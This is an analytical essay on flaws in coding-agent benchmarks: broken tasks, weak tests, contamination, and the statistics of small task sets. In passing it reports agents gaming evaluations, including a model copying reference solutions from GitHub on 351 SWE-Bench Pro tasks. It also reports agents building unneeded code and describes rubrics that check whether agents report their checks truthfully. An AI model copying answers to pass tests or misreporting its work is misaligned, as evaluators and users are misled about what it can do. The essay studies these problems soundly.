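Yet the best model had passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Even if all 144 of its failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 or 105 of the 249. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, later averaged 93.9%, or about 30 failures per attempt at the benchmark, so it must also have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed tasks.

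Lax tests explain some of these passes. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests check only what happens after errors, so a cache that never stores anything would pass. But too few tasks have this flaw to account for all the passes. OpenAI's first review classed about 30 tasks as having low-coverage tests, and the second about 69.

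| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest broken tasks that the best model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks classed mainly as having lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest other broken tasks that it must have passed | 26 | 36 |

Some of those 26 or 36 tasks may have had lax tests as a secondary flaw. A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing the hidden detail. In one SWE-Gym task, the request was to discourage a certain use of pandas, and the hidden test required the developers' exact warning message. All eight attempts in one training batch added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed.

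### Memorised and copied solutions

Models are more likely to guess such details if the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in their training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that had seemed almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that isn't specified in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

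OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to extract memorised details from three other models over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or reference patches. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the bug description and the exact change. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them to the other models, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorised.

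Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that figure for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed the models each issue a little at a time, without the code, and had experts check whether the models added details they hadn't been given. Every model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and actual patch or test content for more than 18%.

To see whether familiarity with a project raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewriting the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting the relevant parts without changing what they do. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise didn't lower pass rates on tasks created after the models' release, so it doesn't seem to make tasks harder in general. Part of the drop could come from models no longer being able to use ordinary knowledge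 of well-known projects, which would also help a programmer at work. The drop may therefore overstate the effect of memorised answers.

An agent with internet access can look up the answer instead of remembering it. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 passes, or almost 16% of the benchmark. Copying is especially effective on broken tasks, because the reference patch satisfies even hidden requirements that nobody could infer.

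### What an audit of failures misses

The February audit began with tasks that o3 had trouble passing, so it couldn't measure how often lax tests let wrong solutions through. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, posted online soon after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, found that lax tests were the most common problem. It also found a task whose tests reject correct solutions because they require an "is not one of" comparison to behave like "is one of". Claude did much of the checking, so some of the verdicts may be wrong, but a random sample is much better suited to estimating how common each flaw is.

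*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) audited passing runs instead. For each one, an AI agent looked for requirements that the solution might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task really required the behaviour. By this standard, 29.2% of the passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro were wrong, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

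*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had reported a much higher figure for SWE-bench Verified, where its additional tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The two studies tested different agents, which could explain part of the gap. The new tests may also have been too strict. According to Wu and colleagues, an inspection of all 500 tasks before the main evaluation found 53 with new tests that depended on behaviour specific to the reference patch. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests, but tests added to fix lax ones can easily be too narrow.

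Moving to a new benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch to avoid inheriting weak ones. Even so, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing runs on DeepSWE. Their verdicts rely on language models' readings of the requirements, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

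### Removing tasks because models fail them

Dropping the tasks that no model solves is the easiest way to clean a benchmark, since many of them are broken, but it also removes tasks that are merely hard. In the invented example, dropping every task that the first model fails would remove 42 sound tasks and leave 8 broken ones that it passed. The model's score would rise to 100% because only tasks it passed would remain.

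Dropping the tasks that the model never solved would be a poor way to remove flawed tasks from Zhang and colleagues' sample. It would remove only 57 of the 142 flawed tasks, leaving 60% in place, and would also discard 20 tasks without this flaw. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the original set and on revised versions of it. Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no average improvement over the original set on two other benchmarks, while replacing or repairing the tasks that failed the audit raised scores by more than two points.

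A better method is to use failures only to decide which tasks to inspect. Dan and colleagues did this for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI and Reflection AI's revision of Scale AI's original benchmark. AI agents flagged 200 tasks, partly by comparing the instructions with the tests and partly by analysing failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Engineers then examined every flag and left 43 of the 200 tasks unchanged. When they edited an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text alone.

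This check matters because an edit can remove one ambiguity and leave another. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instruction led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", and no system had solved the task. Once the instruction included removing the ".app" ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried passed.

The revision removed 89 tasks and changed 391 of the 642 it kept. The 480 removed or changed tasks are 66% of the original benchmark, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of them had problems mainly in the grading software or test environment. Unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked solutions or insufficient tests affected 212 tasks, or 29% of the original benchmark.

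Claude Opus 5 now resolves 99.4% of the tasks. Some tasks got extra scrutiny partly because it had failed them, which may have raised its score relative to models whose failures nobody examined. The effect is probably small, since the analysis of failed runs flagged only 54 tasks and engineers made the final decisions.

To separate the systems again, Dan and colleagues published a Hard subset of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Any flaws that survived the cleaning are likely to be more common there. Each task has been solved by at least one run, which rules out impossible tasks but not those that can only be solved with a lucky guess. Engineers edited the instructions for 39 of the 51 tasks after the selection, so some may no longer be hard.

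Researchers can choose hard tasks without using model failures. For SWE-bench Verified, human annotators estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and Brand and Denain report that about 9% of the tasks were expected to take over an hour. Choosing tasks by these estimates could still include broken ones, but it wouldn't favor them just because models fail them.

### A published audit and a second score

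How a benchmark should be cleaned also depends on what counts as a flaw. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score SWE-Bench Pro's tests for strength, relevance and freedom from needless implementation details. Only 461 of the 731 tasks reached the required score, compared with the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repaired many tasks instead of removing them. A score on a "clean" subset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who cleaned it and how.

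Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that reports what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the organisers did to limit leaks. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect.

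The second score would be useful even when it doesn't change the ranking. In the invented example, only the score on the sound tasks shows that the better model has solved most of what was left to solve. For this to work, the organisers need to settle the list of sound tasks before they evaluate a new model. Otherwise a developer could look for flaws only in the tasks its model failed.

However, full publication would reveal the hidden details that each test requires, and future models could use them to pass the broken tasks. OpenAI recommends password protection for benchmark data, and organisers could protect these details in the same way. They could publish the verdict for each task and give researchers the supporting evidence on request.

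OpenAI hasn't even published the verdicts for individual tasks from either audit, according to Ganhotra. This makes its commercial interest harder to dismiss. The Decoder noted in February that contaminated benchmarks can make OpenAI's rivals look better. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

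The main findings don't depend on trusting OpenAI, however. Its first example of contamination was its own model, and in July it rejected the benchmark it had recommended in February. Scale AI had a strong incentive to defend SWE-Bench Pro, yet it later repaired or removed most of the tasks. The exact shares are less certain. If other researchers had the per-task verdicts, they could check the shares and recalculate the stage reports that count these tasks as agent failures.

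## What can be concluded from a benchmark with few tasks

Realistic coding tasks take a lot of work to write and check, so many newer benchmarks have few of them, and removing broken tasks leaves even fewer. A small benchmark can separate a strong agent from a weak one, but it often can't rank agents with similar scores or show reliably where they fail.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 tasks written by senior engineers, each built around a place where a leading model had failed. An attempt passes only if it meets all the most important criteria in a hidden rubric. More than half of those criteria concern something other than working code, such as whether the agent reports truthfully what it checked. Each of 19 models attempted every task three times. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 46.1%.

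Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark with only ten tasks, all from companies' private code. This benchmark is different from RealSWE. In one task, the agent has to make a billing service charge each customer the right tax. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs. Their pass rates range from 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code to 16.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

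### How precise a score from 60 tasks is

A model's 180 attempts at sudo L7 include three at each task, so they are not independent evidence. The correlation r between two attempts by the same model at the same task is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model either always passes or always fails each task.

If the pass rate is p, a single attempt has variance p(1 − p). The sum of three attempts at a task has three such variances and six covariances, so their average has variance p(1 − p)(1 + 2r)/3. Averaging over 60 tasks divides this by 60. A 95% interval therefore extends on either side of the score by

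$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1+2r)}{180}}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, this is 7.3 percentage points if r is 0 and 12.7 points if r is 1. The effective sample size gives the same result in another form. For n attempts in total, with m attempts per task,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Sudo L7's leaderboard doesn't include the per-task results needed to calculate r, but other evaluations suggest that r is usually high. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, and r was about 0.66. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, and the spread between runs implies an r of about 0.7 for Devstral 2 in their minimal harness and 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in a different harness. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five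 times each. It passed 42 every time and 6 never, which puts r above 0.9.

The correlation can also be low. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI assistants answering questions with tools. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the 26 hardest questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. The table shows what different values of r would mean for the two coding benchmarks.

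| r | Sudo L7: effective size of 180 attempts | Sudo L7: interval at a 50% pass rate | Real-SWE: effective size of 80 runs | Real-SWE: limit with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | ±7.3 points | 80 | None |
| 0.5 | 90 | ±10.3 points | 17.8 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 72 | ±11.5 points | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 60 | ±12.7 points | 10 | 10 |

A difference between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores vary. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 6.1 points, but the gap would have to exceed 10.3 points to be significant even if r were 0. The leaderboard therefore doesn't establish an order among the top three. Fable 5.2's lead of 20.0 points over its predecessor, Fable 5.1, is significant even if r is 1. The top three also lead each of the bottom 13 models by at least 27.2 points, which is significant even if r is 1.

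Opus 5.5's lead of 12.2 points over GPT-6.1 Sol, the next model down, is harder to judge. It would be significant if r were below about 0.24, but based on the other evaluations, r is probably not that low.

Even the 12.7-point interval assumes that the 60 tasks are independent. They come from 25 repositories, and a model that misunderstands one repository may fail several of its tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that account for such groups. Miller found that these were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The effect should be much smaller for sudo L7, which has only two or three tasks per repository.

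### Why more runs can't replace tasks

Real-SWE has 640 runs, more than many benchmarks with more tasks, but each configuration's score depends on only ten tasks. Replacing one task could change the score by up to 10 points, no matter how many times the agent attempted it. As the number of runs per task grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by r. If r is 0.75, eight runs per task are equivalent to 12.8 independent runs in total, and a million runs per task would be equivalent to 13.3.

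Mustahsan and colleagues show the same thing with variances. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between attempts at the same task, then for T tasks with m attempts each,

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tm}$$

More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. If r is 0.75, attempting 80 different tasks once each would give an interval 2.5 times narrower than attempting ten tasks eight times each. New tasks cost far more than new attempts, especially when they require licensed company code.

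Repeated runs are still useful for measuring performance on a particular set of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If r is 0.75, the 80 runs estimate Fable 5.1's pass rate on these ten tasks to within about 5 points. A company deciding whether to use the model on its own code needs the pass rate on similar tasks, which the runs estimate far less precisely.

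Published error bars don't always account for how results would differ on other tasks. For example, the DeepSWE leaderboard reports a confidence interval for variation between runs on its 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36, but these figures also apply to repeated runs on the same 500 tasks.

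Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why repeating a benchmark isn't enough to rank two models. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The run-to-run error is zero, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

### Intervals for small samples and extreme rates

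The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few results or the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent fails all ten tasks, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks whose true pass rates they knew. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval for a pass rate p̂ from n independent results is

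$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For zero passes in ten, it runs from 0% to 28%. The simplest Bayesian interval starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, and here it also has an upper limit of about 28%.

For Fable 5.1 on Real-SWE, the Wilson interval is 29% to 50% if the 80 runs are treated as independent, but 18% to 65% with the effective sample size of 12.8. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, in last place, is 5% to 43%, so the two models' intervals overlap considerably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that using an effective sample size in such a formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model in which each task has its own pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of this kind gave reliable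 intervals for small samples of grouped questions.

Another method is to resample whole tasks. For sudo L7, an evaluator would draw 60 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all three attempts at each, and recalculate the score, doing this thousands of times. This keeps correlated attempts together and should work fairly well for 60 tasks with a pass rate near 50%. It is unreliable for ten tasks, because resampling gave intervals that were too narrow in Bowyer and colleagues' small samples.

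Miller recommends the normal approximation for benchmarks with many questions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many questions are enough. The Wilson interval is almost as easy to calculate and gives similar results to the normal approximation on large benchmarks, so there is little reason not to use it.

### Comparing models task by task

Comparing two models' overall scores ignores that both attempted the same tasks. Suppose model A passes 30 of 60 tasks and model B passes 22, with one attempt per task. The strength of the evidence that A is better depends on how many tasks both passed.

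| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes everything B passes | 22 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 0.008 |
| Unrelated results | 11 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 0.20 |

The p-values come from the sign test, which uses only the tasks where the models' results differ. If the models were equally good, each such task would be as likely to favour B as A. An 8–0 split would then be very unlikely, but a 19–11 split would be fairly ordinary.

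For average scores, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance between the two models' scores. Models usually find the same tasks hard, so this covariance is positive and the paired interval is narrower. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that paired analysis roughly halves the variance on most benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it reduces the gap needed for significance from about 11 points to 8. Combining it with averaging over several attempts per problem reduces the gap to between 2 and 4 points.

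Comparing results task by task could settle the comparison between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. If their results on the 60 tasks had a correlation of just over 0.5, the 12.2-point gap would be significant even if r were 1. Halving the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so this gap would probably be significant or close to it. The 6.1-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is much less likely to be significant, since it would need a correlation of about 0.86 if r is 0.75. Only the benchmark's makers can check these correlations, because the leaderboard gives one pass rate per model.

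Pairing results by task helps little when there are only ten tasks. For the difference to be significant under the sign test, one configuration would have to do better on at least six tasks and worse on none, or better on eight and worse on one.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a benchmark would detect 80% of the time. Under the assumptions from one of Miller's examples, that difference is about 17 points for sudo L7 and 35 points for Real-SWE, even with paired comparisons. The highest and lowest scores on the Real-SWE leaderboard are less than 23 points apart. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest difference that Real-SWE would detect 80% of the time would be 30 points.

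### Small numbers inside a stage report

A stage report divides a benchmark's failures into smaller groups. Suppose an agent attempts 60 tasks once each and fails 18, nine of them while searching for the right code. Search then accounts for 50% of the failures, but the 95% Wilson interval is 29% to 71%, so its true share could be less than a third or well over half.

The interval gets wider as the agent improves, because there are fewer failures to divide among the stages. The table assumes that search always accounts for half of the failures.

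| Failed tasks out of 60 | Search failures | Share of failures (95% interval) | Share of all tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 50% (33% to 67%) | 25% (16% to 37%) |
| 18 | 9 | 50% (29% to 71%) | 15% (8% to 26%) |
| 6 | 3 | 50% (19% to 81%) | 5% (2% to 14%) |

As failures become rarer, the share of failures that occur at a given stage gets less precise, even though the share of all tasks that fail at that stage gets more precise. Labelling errors also change the share of failures more. If a judge moves one failure from search to another stage, search's share changes by about 3 percentage points when there are 30 failures and by about 17 when there are six. Broken tasks also distort the share more for a strong agent, because they make up more of its failures.

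A stage's share of failures can also mislead when there is no sampling error. If developers fix the nine failures outside search, the search share rises from 50% to 100%, although the agent fails at search as often as before. A stage report should therefore also give the number of failures at each stage and their share of all runs. In this example, search failures would stay at nine, or 15% of all tasks, so readers could see that search had not become worse.

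If each task is run three times and the same 18 tasks fail every time, there will be 54 failures, but the evidence about which stages cause trouble still comes from 18 tasks. An interval calculated as if all 54 failures were independent would be much too narrow, so the calculation should group runs by task.

Sudo L7's rubric creates similar small groups of tasks, because it labels criteria with eight kinds of behaviour. An attempt can fail because of the criteria for truthful reporting in 48 of the 60 tasks, but because of those for practical judgment, which includes reusing existing code, in only seven. An agent that met the practical-judgment criteria in all seven tasks could still fail such criteria in up to 35% of similar tasks.

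The check of possible graders for the benchmark also used a small sample. GPT-6 Astra preferred the same attempt as an engineer in 9 of 15 pairs. Heiner and colleagues give an exact interval of 32% to 84% for the agreement rate, so the model could be worse than guessing or agree with the engineer fairly often.

### Searching through many comparisons

A report with many stages and subgroups is also more likely to show a difference that isn't real. Eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant difference between two equally good agents. Testing each of four stages in each of five programming languages requires 20 such tests, which raises the chance to 64%.

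In small groups of tasks, these chance findings look dramatic because only a large difference can be significant. If two models attempt sudo L7's seven practical-judgment tasks once each, one must pass at least six tasks that the other fails, and fail none that the other passes, for the difference to be significant. Someone who reported only that result would appear to have found an overwhelming advantage, even if they had searched through dozens of comparisons to find it.

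The simplest protection is to choose the comparison before seeing the results. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Sudo L7's 19 models form 171 pairs, and 78 of the gaps are significant in Heiner and colleagues' conservative case, where r is 1. After a Bonferroni correction for all 171, 38 remain significant. In each of these, one of the top three models leads one of the bottom 13.

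Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 is no longer statistically significant after this correction. A researcher who noticed the gap while looking through the leaderboard would need to correct for the other 170 comparisons. But whether a new model improves on its predecessor is an obvious question to ask in advance, and a researcher who planned only that test wouldn't need the correction.

The 78 gaps aren't independent of each other either. If Fable 5.2 had a lucky set of attempts, all 18 of its comparisons benefited. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) examines this kind of overlap on SWE-bench Verified, where 134 leaderboard entries form 8,911 pairs. It estimates how often two entries score within 5 points of each other. Accounting for the shared entries made the interval around that estimate more than twice as wide.

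A promising result from a search is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on new tasks. Rerunning the agent on the same tasks can show whether the result was due to lucky attempts, but not whether it came from an unusual set of tasks.

### What small benchmarks can do well

A single task can prove that a failure is possible, without a confidence interval. In one sudo L7 task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. The app could already do this, and Opus 5.5 had come across the relevant code, but it built a second system anyway and wrote 267 passing tests for it. This shows that a capable agent can build something unnecessary and test it thoroughly. It doesn't show how often this happens, especially since the benchmark's designers looked for tasks that models fail.

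A single success can also be informative if nobody could get it by luck. Wang points out that no one would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Most hard benchmark tasks aren't like that, because some models already solve them some of the time. Wang suggests that benchmarks with fewer, harder tasks will need to get more information from each attempt than a pass or a fail. Stage reports and detailed rubrics can provide that information, though they help more with understanding the failures on those tasks than with estimating how common such failures are elsewhere.

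Small task sets can also detect large differences, such as the leads of sudo L7's top three over its bottom 13. When Huang randomly dropped half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, only 1.9% of pairs of entries changed order, and another 1% were tied before or after the tasks were dropped. Many of those entries have scores that are far apart, so this doesn't show that 250 tasks can rank close competitors.

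A few tasks can rank systems nearly the same way as a full benchmark if they are chosen using the systems' results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) selected tasks this way for 16 systems on many benchmarks. The rankings from the selected tasks had correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 with the full rankings, depending on the benchmark. Such a subset could serve as a quick first check of a new system, but its accuracy needs to be tested separately on systems whose results weren't used to choose the tasks.

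Finally, researchers can use small sets of tasks to decide what a larger study should test. Heiner and colleagues consider two explanations for why some agents both miss hidden dangers and build things nobody needs. Agents may accept requests without examining them, and then more scrutiny should reduce both kinds of failure. Or there may be a tradeoff between scrutiny and compliance, so that agents that catch more dangers also object to more harmless requests. A few cases aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by comparing agents of similar overall strength on a larger set with both kinds of task.
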